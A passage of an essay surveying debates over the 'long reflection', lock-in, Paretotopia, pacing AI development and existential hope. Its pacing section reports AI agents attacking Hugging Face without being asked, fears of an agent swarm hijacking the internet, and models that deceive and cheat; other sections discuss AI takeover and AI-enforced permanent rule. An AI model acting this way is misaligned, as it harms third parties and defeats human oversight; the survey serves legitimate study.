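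Stocker extends MacAskill's point about Aristotle, who defended slavery partly because his society depended on it. Philosophers in the long reflection would have the same motive to defend whatever made their own society possible. If people had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, their philosophers might be reluctant to conclude that those AIs had mattered.

Ord can reply that some routes to safety commit humanity to much less than others. A treaty that allows inspectors into laboratories is a serious political change, but later generations can amend it. That gives him another reason to prefer minimal international constraints to a world state. His reply is weak, however, if modest agreements are not enough and safety requires universal surveillance or a new kind of human being. The EA Forum entry concludes from such trade-offs that dividing humanity's strategy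 into two stages may make no sense. In his 2026 comments, Ord calls this sequence a simplification but still thinks the order is roughly right.

### Would somebody break the pause?

A pause of 10,000 years would span about 500 generations, and Stocker doubts that they would all make sacrifices for people more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Some groups would also have strong reasons to break the pause. If the first group to leave for the stars could claim most of the galaxy, each might decide to go before its rivals did, much as the Allies built nuclear weapons partly because they feared that Germany would. Stocker argues that the more likely somebody is to break the pause, the less anyone gains by keeping to it, until nobody does. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

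The last step does not always follow. Suppose each group values a completed reflection at 10, leaving first at 6 and being left behind at 1. If p is the chance that someone else will leave first, then waiting is worth 10(1 − p) + p, which is more than 6 when p is below about 44%. Groups that trust each other enough will therefore keep waiting, and inspections that make it difficult to leave secretly could sustain that trust.

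But trust would have to last as long as the pause. If 100 groups can leave and each has a 0.1% chance per century of doing so, the chance that none will leave is 74% over 300 years, but only about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. The objection is therefore much more serious for MacAskill's early figures than for a pause of a few centuries.

What people have to give up also matters. In a forum discussion of the proposal, one commenter thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that would let people live beyond 120. Nearly everyone would want such a treatment for themselves and their parents. The same commenter thought people might be able to delay technologies that are very expensive and offer no clear personal benefit. Sending ships to other galaxies fits that description, but superintelligent AI doesn't, because whoever builds it could become extremely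 rich and powerful.

### Could ordinary life make the pause impossible?

Robin Hanson, who proposed the great filter, called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices by different people push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that is extremely hard to undo. For example, nobody planned the movement of people from farms to cities, which no government could now reverse.

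Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few exceptional disasters, such as a nuclear war. Hanson thinks the coordination required would amount to a "world government". He also doubts that the pause would end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussion might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong the pause forever.

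In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man. Ord says he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, until people had assessed the risks. He says they never proposed banning all new technologies and choices until people had proved them safe or finished reflecting.

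That is a good answer to the charge that the pause would freeze society, but Hanson's reading had some basis. In 2018 MacAskill spoke of tens of thousands of years in which people would not really try to build civilisation in any particular way. In 2022 he suggested that international laws might have to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others, which would require a good deal of government to enforce.

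Ord's answer also doesn't deal with slow changes that nobody chooses. One forum commenter suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson replied that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people will go to any lengths to reverse it. A useful rule has to fall between these extremes, and someone has to decide where. People could more easily agree to delay a launch to another star than to delay a gradual change in what parents teach their children, although over several centuries that change might affect the future just as much.

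The risk that a pause never ends is also serious. A 1% chance of permanent stagnation would be an expected loss thousands of times greater than the loss of galaxies over 10,000 years. To reduce this risk, the pause could expire unless each generation renewed it, so that a small group could no longer prolong it by veto. But a small group might then be able to end it by blocking renewal, and anyone who wanted to leave for the stars would only have to wait for the next vote.

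### Would people think worse in isolation?

A forum critic writing as Larks argued in 2022 that a long reflection might make people worse at thinking. Larks presents this as an exercise in finding what could go wrong. The argument assumes that growth would largely stop during the reflection, though Larks admits that MacAskill and Ord do not clearly propose this.

People usually discover their errors when something goes badly. Hunters who misunderstand their prey go hungry, and companies that misjudge their customers lose money. Larks thinks such pressures also reward habits that moral philosophy needs, such as following an argument to its end and listening to unwelcome evidence. Without these pressures, ideas would spread because they were pleasant to believe, or because believers could punish everyone else. Larks thinks something like this has happened in universities, where success depends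 heavily on colleagues' opinions. Japan shut itself off from most of the world for over two centuries but, as far as Larks knows, made no great intellectual advance in that time.

An economy without growth could make this worse, because people who can only become richer at someone else's expense will put more effort into politics. They will start from the conclusion that they deserve a larger share and look for moral arguments to support it. MacAskill proposed discouraging lying and brainwashing, but Larks replies that subtler faults, such as rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected result, do more damage.

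MacAskill hopes that migration would provide a check, since people would move from worse societies to better ones. Larks points out that a society could be pleasant to live in because it extorted wealth from its neighbours. The limit on national populations would also weaken this check, because popular countries might have to turn people away. Larks concludes that people should reflect while they continue to grow and settle other galaxies.

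It is less clear that settlement would solve the problem. If an economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large, roughly a million times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Settling space could not sustain such growth, because even at the speed of light the volume people could reach would increase only with the cube of time. Growth has to slow eventually whether or not people pause. Until then, the version of the long reflection Ord now defends would leave commerce, science and political competition in place.

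Competition is also a poor guide to morality because it rewards societies that are rich or strong. MacAskill points out that neither fast economic growth nor a high birth rate makes a society morally superior. Larks is more convincing in saying that moral ideas need testing. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* made the same point about long chains of reasoning. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 36% chance, and people find the mistakes by trying things. This favours many small experiments, which a long reflection could allow as long as people could abandon failed ones.

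Gloor raised a different worry in reply to Larks. People often form their moral convictions in response to urgent problems such as poverty or war. In a world that had solved these problems, people might approach ethics more like writing a novel, and arrive at different values. He does not think this would necessarily be worse, but it means there is no neutral setting in which to reflect.

### What if there is no single answer?

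Stocker's final objection is that there may be nothing for the reflection to discover, because there may be several good ways to organise a society, each with its own character, and no best one. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought good values can be incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have influenced each other for two thousand years, but Stocker argues that nobody has created a state that fully satisfies the classical ideal without violating Christian morality. Even within the classical tradition, Athens and Sparta could not agree.

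People could still learn a lot from the attempt. They might find that some ways of life are bad on every view, and that others conflict less than they seemed to. In 2018, MacAskill allowed for permanent disagreement. He suggested that part of civilisation might pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss. He also considered dividing the universe among everyone alive and letting them trade. With 10 billion people and 20 billion galaxies within reach, each person would receive two galaxies. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but worried that if one view was correct, many people would miss it. His estimate of flourishing also depends on whether reflection would produce agreement, and whether trade could make up for its absence.

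The possibility that there is no answer makes it harder to know when to stop reflecting. A search for a proof ends when someone finds one, but a search for a good compromise can always continue. Stocker wonders why anyone who enjoyed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would want it to end.

### Deep reflection: could AI shorten the wait?

Many of these objections would be much weaker if the reflection took only a few years. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that it could. Once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted thinking might achieve more than people could in a thousand years. Supporters therefore call it a "deep reflection", a name that describes its thoroughness without implying a length. At a risk of 1% per century, ten years would carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, compared with 63% for 10,000 years. One generation could complete the reflection, so it would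 not depend on the patience of 500 generations.

Stocker considered this reply in 2020 and thought it was the best one available. He cites an estimate that all human thought to date amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second, enough to repeat all of it in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build the machine, and they could make a disastrous and permanent mistake while doing so. It is also far from obvious that more computation would solve philosophical problems.

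The order of events is also a difficulty for Ord, who says he always imagined the long reflection coming before superintelligence and believes MacAskill did too. He would rather people used narrower, safer tools, and mentions Wikipedia and theorem provers as models. MacAskill's 2018 interviews suggest a different order, because the reflection he described would require very capable AI from the start. AI agents would do moral philosophy, finding arguments and perhaps creating instructive new experiences, while people kept the final judgement and handed it over only gradually, if at all.

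The choice between the two versions depends on how dangerous the AI is and how safe people could be without it. Suppose building superintelligence carries a one in ten risk of catastrophe, which is Ord's estimate for AI this century, and people then need only ten years to reflect in safety. Reflecting for 1,000 years without superintelligence would be about equally dangerous if the background risk were 1% per century, and only a tenth as dangerous if it were 0.1%. The slower version therefore appeals only to people who think humanity can become quite safe and can keep anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime.

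### The long self-correction

Dai thinks both versions misdescribe the problem. The word "reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think, and that they could safely build powerful technology once they, or AIs working for them, had thought enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people are too flawed to be trusted with the result. They fall for flattery and plausible arguments, and greatly overestimate their own ability at philosophy and long-term strategy. He expects these faults to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence.

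He takes some hope from the moral and philosophical progress people have made over very long periods, although nobody quite knows why it happened. He would protect the conditions that made this progress possible and prevent anyone from gaining the power to end it permanently, but he doesn't assume that it will succeed.

Ord replied that he would endorse both projects and sees them as parts of the same thing. He too views the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over about three thousand years. He is wary of formalising it, because a bad design might trap people in a mistake. If humanity can avoid getting stuck, he expects it to succeed given enough time.

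Dai and Ord still disagree about when humanity would be safe. Dai thinks existential security can come only after most of the correction is done, because people who are still badly flawed may go wrong during the process or become overconfident and end it too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That hope is reasonable for errors like a failing institution, but less reasonable for a society that has gradually lost interest in looking for errors.

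Another participant doubted that any process of reflection would reliably lead people to what they truly value. The order in which someone reads history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy may affect how they judge each one, so two versions of the same process could end in fierce disagreement. People can also be wrong about situations they have never experienced. A teenager may feel sure that she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years and discover in her first month of work that she hates it. She could still change her mind, but a civilisation that had converted the whole universe into what it thought it wanted could not. The participant preferred to move forward a little at a time, see what happened and discuss what to do next.

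Will Aldred (2024) notes in *Long Reflection Reading List* that Cotton-Barratt prefers not to use the name "long reflection" for a similar reason. Cotton-Barratt is not sure that reflection would be a distinct phase. People might keep reflecting into the deep future, dealing with new questions, some of them local, as they arose. Humanity would then not finish reflecting before it began to act, and would have to decide separately how long to wait before each irreversible step.

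## By what route, and in what order, could a civilisation get there?

If people have to judge each irreversible step separately, the order of the steps may matter as much as where they lead. The simplest order is Ord's, in which humanity first reaches security, then reflects, then achieves its potential. He says little about the last phase because the purpose of the reflection is to work out what that phase should involve.

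Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has an 80% chance of becoming secure, a 50% chance of then reflecting well, and a 90% chance of carrying out what it decides. The chance of completing all three phases is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%. Raising any one of these chances by a tenth of its value would raise the total by a tenth, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine where to start. The argument for starting with security is that survivors can work on the other two phases later.

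It fails if, as Stocker feared, becoming safe settles questions that people meant to reflect on later. If a dictator made humanity perfectly secure but cut the chance of good reflection to 5%, the total would fall to 4.5%. A version of this worry motivates several of the other routes.

### From a future that happens to one that people choose

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) discusses the ability to choose the future at all, which a long reflection would already require. It describes how the forces one would mention to explain changes in the world have themselves changed, from physics ten billion years ago to biological evolution ten million years ago and culture ten thousand years ago. None of these forces could foresee what came after it. Humans can plan ahead, but mostly on a small or medium scale, such as a building or a vaccination campaign. Nobody planned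 factory farming, which grew out of markets and many people's taste for meat, and which many people find repugnant.

The choice transition is the process by which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to decide which new forces gain influence. It requires a powerful agent or coalition that can foresee those forces, cares about the long term and can coordinate to get what it wants. The world now falls far short on all of these. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D still think that a transition will very probably happen at some point, and that it is unlikely to be reversed, because whoever was steering would foresee threats to their position. Many people with different aims could do the steering, as in a liberal democracy with well-informed voters, but so could an immortal dictator or an AI. The transition is therefore not a eucatastrophe in itself, and could be a catastrophe.

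They regard a long reflection as a natural step shortly afterwards. This complicates Ord's order, because people can maintain a pause only if they can control the competition that would end it. Some ability to steer has to come before the reflection, and probably before lasting security too.

AI could help people coordinate. Two governments could each brief an AI negotiator on their secrets, let the negotiators reach an agreement, and then delete both to prevent leaks. But AI could also allow a few people to run a large country without deputies they had to trust, or fill the economy with ruthless firms unrestrained by human conscience. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D hope that a broad coalition can learn to steer before any single group can seize control. They doubt this is feasible today but think it may become so.

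A reader commenting at Strange Cities, the newsletter that published the essay, thought the essay understated the difficulty. The reader argued that the older forces are mostly forms of Darwinian competition, so steering would mean controlling all competition forever. Suppose two societies start out equal, but one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2% because it spends more on things it values for their own sake. After 500 years the first is about 130 times as large. A coalition that wanted both to survive would have to limit the larger society's growth or make sure that its size did not bring power. The reader added that learning itself may depend on trying things and keeping what works, in which case competition could return through the coalition's own institutions.

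The coalition would only have to control the kinds of competition that could displace it. This is a smaller task than controlling all competition, but the coalition would have to keep succeeding at it for as long as civilisation lasted.

### Could choices made this century last?

Another reason for doubt is that values and institutions have always changed, so the effects of today's choices may "wash out" and leave survival as the only thing worth working on. MacAskill responds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) by looking for effects that could easily have gone another way, would last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the future better or worse.

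He first argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on earth eventually. Failing that, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe at around 50%. With even odds on each, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who thought all these civilisations equally good in expectation should value preventing extinction about 75% less than if humanity were the region's only chance of a civilisation. They would also have little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Most people do think a takeover would be bad for the long term, but that view requires judging one civilisation better than another, which the sceptic says nobody can do.

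MacAskill then describes how a choice could last. His main example, taken from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is an institution that enforces itself. A dominant power trains an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, and makes every military and police robot obey. It stores copies of the AI in several places. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they are still loyal, much as American judges might ask James Madison what he meant if he were alive.

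Copying makes such an institution very durable. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 10% chance of perishing in any given century, and the survivors replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all ten in one century is one in ten billion, or about 0.1% over a billion years. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if no single disaster can destroy several copies, as a civil war might.

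Rulers could also escape Caplan's problem of succession by designing their successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies. In a less extreme case, most new minds are AIs whose makers choose what they will want. A dictatorship would not need to spy on subjects it had designed to approve of it. Even a free society could do harm by ensuring that its children shared its moral opinions, since moral progress may depend on new people reconsidering old questions. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D quote C. S. Lewis, who warned that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker, even if it also gave them wonderful machines.

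Control of space might last even if nobody intended it to. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. If star systems are as easy to defend as he suspects, a rule of "finders keepers" would give most of the universe to whoever was most powerful when the first spacecraft launched, and an auction would give it to whoever was richest.

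A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power, by the same mathematics that lets a civilisation achieve existential security if its risk keeps falling. Even if the chance of losing power stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

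MacAskill compares past upheaval to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. Death, new inventions, foreign rivals and rulers' mistakes have kept societies changing, and he thinks all of these could end. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

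Competition is the weak point here, as it is for the choice transition. Unless someone can control it, values will keep drifting and today's choices may well have no lasting effect. If someone does gain control, it matters enormously who does so first. Lasting effects may also be hard to predict. Nobody in 1787 could have foreseen superintelligence, but MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have shaped the distant future if the United States builds it first and its liberal ideas become part of the order that follows.

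### Postponing what would be permanent

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill concludes that people should delay decisions that might become permanent, and try to improve those they cannot delay. He warns that many of his suggestions may prove useless or even harmful.

His first concern is autocracy. Besides proposing safeguards against coups, he wants to stop existing autocracies from using AI to entrench themselves, and suggests, for example, developing communication tools that are hard to censor. He also worries about any single country, even a democracy, becoming dominant once governments no longer need people's labour. American allies could keep some bargaining power by building more data centres and advanced chip factories.

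In space, MacAskill would delay large-scale mining and settlement. The sun's total output is about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the earth, so the first company or country to use it all could outgrow everyone else without fighting. The restrictions could take effect only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the earth's. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks this might meet little resistance now, because almost nobody in the field expects such travel soon.

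MacAskill would also give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started after five years and took another four. The interim status helped persuade countries to join. MacAskill thinks the same approach would suit the rights of AIs and the ownership of space, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

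For decisions that cannot be delayed, he suggests better voting systems, AI advisers that help people reason, and early public discussion of what rights digital minds should have. He also gives more weight than many longtermists do to disasters that would kill billions without ending humanity. Such a disaster could destroy today's democracies, and he doubts that a rerun of history would produce as many.

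MacAskill's model of the future's value as a product of several factors gives a reason against spreading power. Suppose five groups each make one crucial decision, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is about 17%. A single leader with a 40% chance of getting everything right would do better, even if less likely than each group to be right on its own question. MacAskill recognises this but is wary of acting on it. People who seek power in order to do good often misjudge who is responsible enough to hold it, including themselves, and others will resist them. The example also assumes that a leader who is right on one question is likely to be right on the others, but someone with good judgement about war may have poor judgement about animals.

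A reader's reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, concludes that these measures should help on average, though many may achieve nothing. That is plausible for expiry dates, which do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. It is less clear for measures that keep one country ahead in AI, since MacAskill admits that some of his proposals could contribute to an arms race.

### Why would rivals hold back?

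Any plan to delay needs the cooperation of groups that might gain by going first. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that the wealth AI makes possible could give these groups a reason to cooperate. He calls the aim "Paretotopia", a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, as does the term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

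Drexler assumes that what people gain from resources depends on the logarithm of the amount, so each tenfold increase is worth the same as the last. In the table, two rivals each start with half of the world's resources, and a gain of 1 means having ten times as much as before.

| Total resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Gain from being left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
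| 1.5 times today's | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 times today's | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.30 |

With 50% growth, a rival that takes a 90% share more than doubles its gain and leaves the other side much poorer than it is now. With thousandfold growth, taking that share adds less than a tenth to the rival's gain, and the other side still ends up 200 times as rich as it is now.

Greed adds about a quarter of a point in both rows, so on this model it remains just as attractive in itself. But a greedy rival has more to lose when growth is larger. Suppose that trying to take 90% might start a conflict that left the aggressor no better off than today. With 50% growth, the chance of conflict would have to be above 59% to deter the attempt. With thousandfold growth, 8% would be enough. AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler's later version of the argument, adds that real people probably care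 less about doubling an enormous windfall than the logarithm implies.

MacAskill makes a similar case for a deal between the United States and China. He thinks a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. On average the two are equal, so the guarantee is better only because the last fifth of the pie matters much less than the rest.

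The argument therefore does not work on everyone. A total utilitarian who wants as many galaxies as possible values getting 90% of them 1.8 times as much as getting half, and so would accept up to a 44% chance of conflict to get the larger share. Drexler also concedes that people who want power over others remain a problem, since two rivals cannot both dominate each other. And a country far enough ahead might face less than an 8% chance of effective resistance. Drexler believes good defences could keep weaker parties safe, but says this needs further investigation. Until someone shows how to build such defences, his route depends on preventing the kind of dominance that worries MacAskill.

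His strategy is to prepare agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. Governments will not plan seriously for thousandfold growth while it sounds like science fiction. Meanwhile, researchers and unofficial diplomats can draft policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and the rural poor could all accept. Governments can then adopt these drafts when they get a "hard shove from reality". Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think a cooperative choice transition would be more likely if more people understood what everyone stood to gain.

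### Is it better to slow down?

All of this takes time, and these authors expect AI to leave very little. MacAskill thinks that once AI can do most research, the developments that could lock in the future's course may arrive within years or decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research foundation, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

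Two months later, the head of a leading AI company also called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

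Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of that period's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn more from studying them. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people used it well. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

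Other companies were more receptive than governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which commits him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese suspicion is understandable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. By Drexler's reasoning, China would need a large and credible share of the benefits to have much reason to join.

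In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as pacing and "speed limits" to prevent fully self-improving AI. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged steps similar to the evaluators he proposes. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also thinks that a company that races to set a good example makes its rivals race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

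The case against delay is that people are dying in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, considering only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. Some people warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom's retort is that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Suppose, for illustration, that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 400. Going ahead would then increase their expected lifespan even if it had an 89% chance of killing everyone at once.

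Even so, they may do better to wait, because the risk may fall in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If nearly all the benefit lies in living to see superintelligence, waiting another year is worthwhile for people alive today when the improved chance of success outweighs those deaths. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety research halves it each year, they should wait four years. If it falls by a tenth each year, they should wait ten. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, they should not wait.

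Counting future generations changes the answer far more. If the only drawback of waiting is a 1% risk per century of some other existential catastrophe, and the risk from superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from ten years to about fifty. Much of the dispute over speed is therefore about whose interests count. In a note in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal point of view as well, but left it for future work. A commenter who is apparently Bostrom also writes in the paper's discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one.

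Not everyone alive today accepts the bargain. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom and Amodei are closer on timing than this suggests. For many settings of his models, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). Amodei's argument about bacteria also supports a late pause, since researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. But a late pause carries a political risk that a calculation of lifespans leaves out. During the pause, a few people would control the world's most powerful technology, and they might use the time to make their control permanent.

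### The routes compared

Many of these proposals could work together. Drexler's draft agreements might make Amodei's global coordination possible, and MacAskill's expiry dates would suit almost any new institution. The proposals conflict most over when to build superintelligence. Ord wants it to wait until humanity is secure and has reflected, while Bostrom's calculations favour building it within the lifetimes of people alive today. If companies are only a few years from building it, Ord's sequence is possible only if somebody can slow them down for much longer than the year or two Amodei mentions.

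| Route | What comes first | What it postpones | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's three phases | Existential security | Superintelligence, settling the galaxy and other irreversible steps | Superintelligence arrives early, or becoming safe already settles the big questions |
| Choice transition (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D) | Foresight and coordination in a broad coalition | Deciding what to steer towards | Nobody can control competition, or a single group learns to steer first |
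| Keeping options open (MacAskill) | Preventing concentrated power | Permanent laws and the ownership of space | Rivals refuse to wait, or the effects wash out |
| Paretotopia (Drexler) | Draft agreements on sharing future wealth | Adopting them, until events discredit present policies | One side can safely take everything, or wants power more than wealth |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on speed | The most capable AI, perhaps by a year or two | Governments refuse, rivals cheat, or the extra time is too short |
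| Swift to harbour, slow to berth (Bostrom) | Reaching AGI quickly | Full deployment, briefly | The leader does not pause, or a short pause cannot make the AI safe |

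## Does imagining good futures help to bring them about?

All these routes need people to work for benefits that many of them will not live to see. Since about 2018, several researchers and organisations have tried to encourage such work by asking what a very good future would be like. They use "existential hope" to mean an attitude or a practice, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord used it to mean the chance of an event that would greatly improve humanity's prospects. In the EA Forum discussion *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, someone redesigning a website on the subject says the site collects whatever has given people that feeling, from art to scientific papers.

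A painting of a good future can make someone hopeful without making that future more likely. Hope raises the probability only if it changes what people do and their actions help.

### What does the Foresight Institute's programme do?

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The programme grew out of a website founded by Allison Duettmann, now the institute's president. Moore (2018) quotes her call for people to move from fatalism to an "intelligent optimism", which holds that wonderful futures are within reach "if we reach for them". She wanted the site to offer practical suggestions as well as philosophy, so each topic had a reading list and ideas for action.

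In February 2023 the institute held a one-day workshop in San Francisco, with Ord and Hanson among the speakers. The question in the announcement, *Existential Hope Day satellite to EAG Bay Area February 27*, was how to improve the chances of a really good outcome and not only of survival. Participants wrote six scenarios, which Duettmann and Erkers (2023) describe in *Existential Hope Day 2023*. The scenarios included AI that helps people learn faster and settle conflicts, a society spread across space habitats, AI that helps individuals live by their own values, flying bicycles powered by unlimited clean energy, and a version of Drexler's Paretotopia in which AI mediates between communities.

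The remaining scenario, "Good Singularity", describes a world where technology advances at the best possible rate and in line with human values. Everyone receives a basic income, people protect wildlife, and a "true truth system" keeps institutions honest. In ten years there are fewer wars, Congress has higher approval ratings and activist groups form more quickly, and in 50 years the whole vision has come true.

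These are signs that things have gone well, not steps that anyone could take. The scenario does not explain who would choose the best rate of progress or how they would enforce it, and Amodei, Bostrom and Ord disagree on these questions. Another group did better by naming two problems its own scenario would have to solve: how to protect people's privacy when they use AI, and how to prevent a few people from controlling it. It would be unfair to expect a finished strategy from one day's work, but describing success does not explain how to achieve it.

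The programme's later scenarios are more specific. *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces AI Pathways, a project that sets out two possible courses for AI up to 2035. In one, people build powerful systems that extend human abilities but have little capacity to act on their own. The other follows Buterin's idea of decentralised defence, and Buterin contributed. Both include timelines and the conditions that would make them possible, which critics can check.

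The institute also launched a free online course in "worldbuilding" in April 2025 to reach a wider public. Foresight Institute's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope* describes worldbuilding as the structured design of plausible future scenarios. In each module, students watch a short video, read further and work on a scenario of their own, according to *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*. The lecturers include Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. Announcing the course in *elteerkers's Quick takes*, elte (2025) admitted that it probably contained no new ideas for readers who already worried about AI. It was meant to bring in newcomers, especially people without technical jobs.

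The programme's own page, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, also lists a podcast and seven fellowships a year for young scientists and entrepreneurs, and names Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, among the fellows. The money comes partly from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a grant of $485,000 to expand the programme and involve more of the world in it. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) records an earlier grant of $1 million, also meant to support the programme. Grants, courses and fellowships show that people find the idea attractive, but not that anyone has done something useful because of it.

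### Beard: hope without a utopia

SJ Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, places more hope in what people can do together than in technology. In *Existential Hope*, Beard (2025) argues that humanity's future depends on people overcoming their sense of individual powerlessness and discovering shared hopes. According to the Centre's summary of a talk by Beard, humanity may be the first species on earth that can foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it. By the Centre's account, this ability took generations to build, as dreamers, engineers and activists gradually taught people how to explore possible futures, respond to complex hazards and cooperate across borders.

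Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, explains that for Beard hope comes from the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to want to solve them with others. Hope of this kind doesn't require cheerfulness. Beard distrusts both utopias and heroic attempts to save the world, and closes with Archbishop Desmond Tutu on *ubuntu*, an African idea of humanity that stresses belonging and relationships. Cherry also highlights Beard's claim that the forces threatening humanity as a whole already oppress its most vulnerable members. If so, some work against present injustice is also work on existential risk.

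In the Foresight Institute podcast interview *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard discussed why aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous. Beard said that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire, and that people can follow their own sense of what is right. Beard also said that decisions about AI should draw on the experience of many kinds of people, not only experts.

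This is close to Popper's piecemeal approach and has the same advantage that nobody needs to know what the best future is. But it relies on moral instincts that have often failed, as they did over slavery. Bringing more people into a decision helps when the victims are among them, but farmed animals and people who do not exist yet cannot take part.

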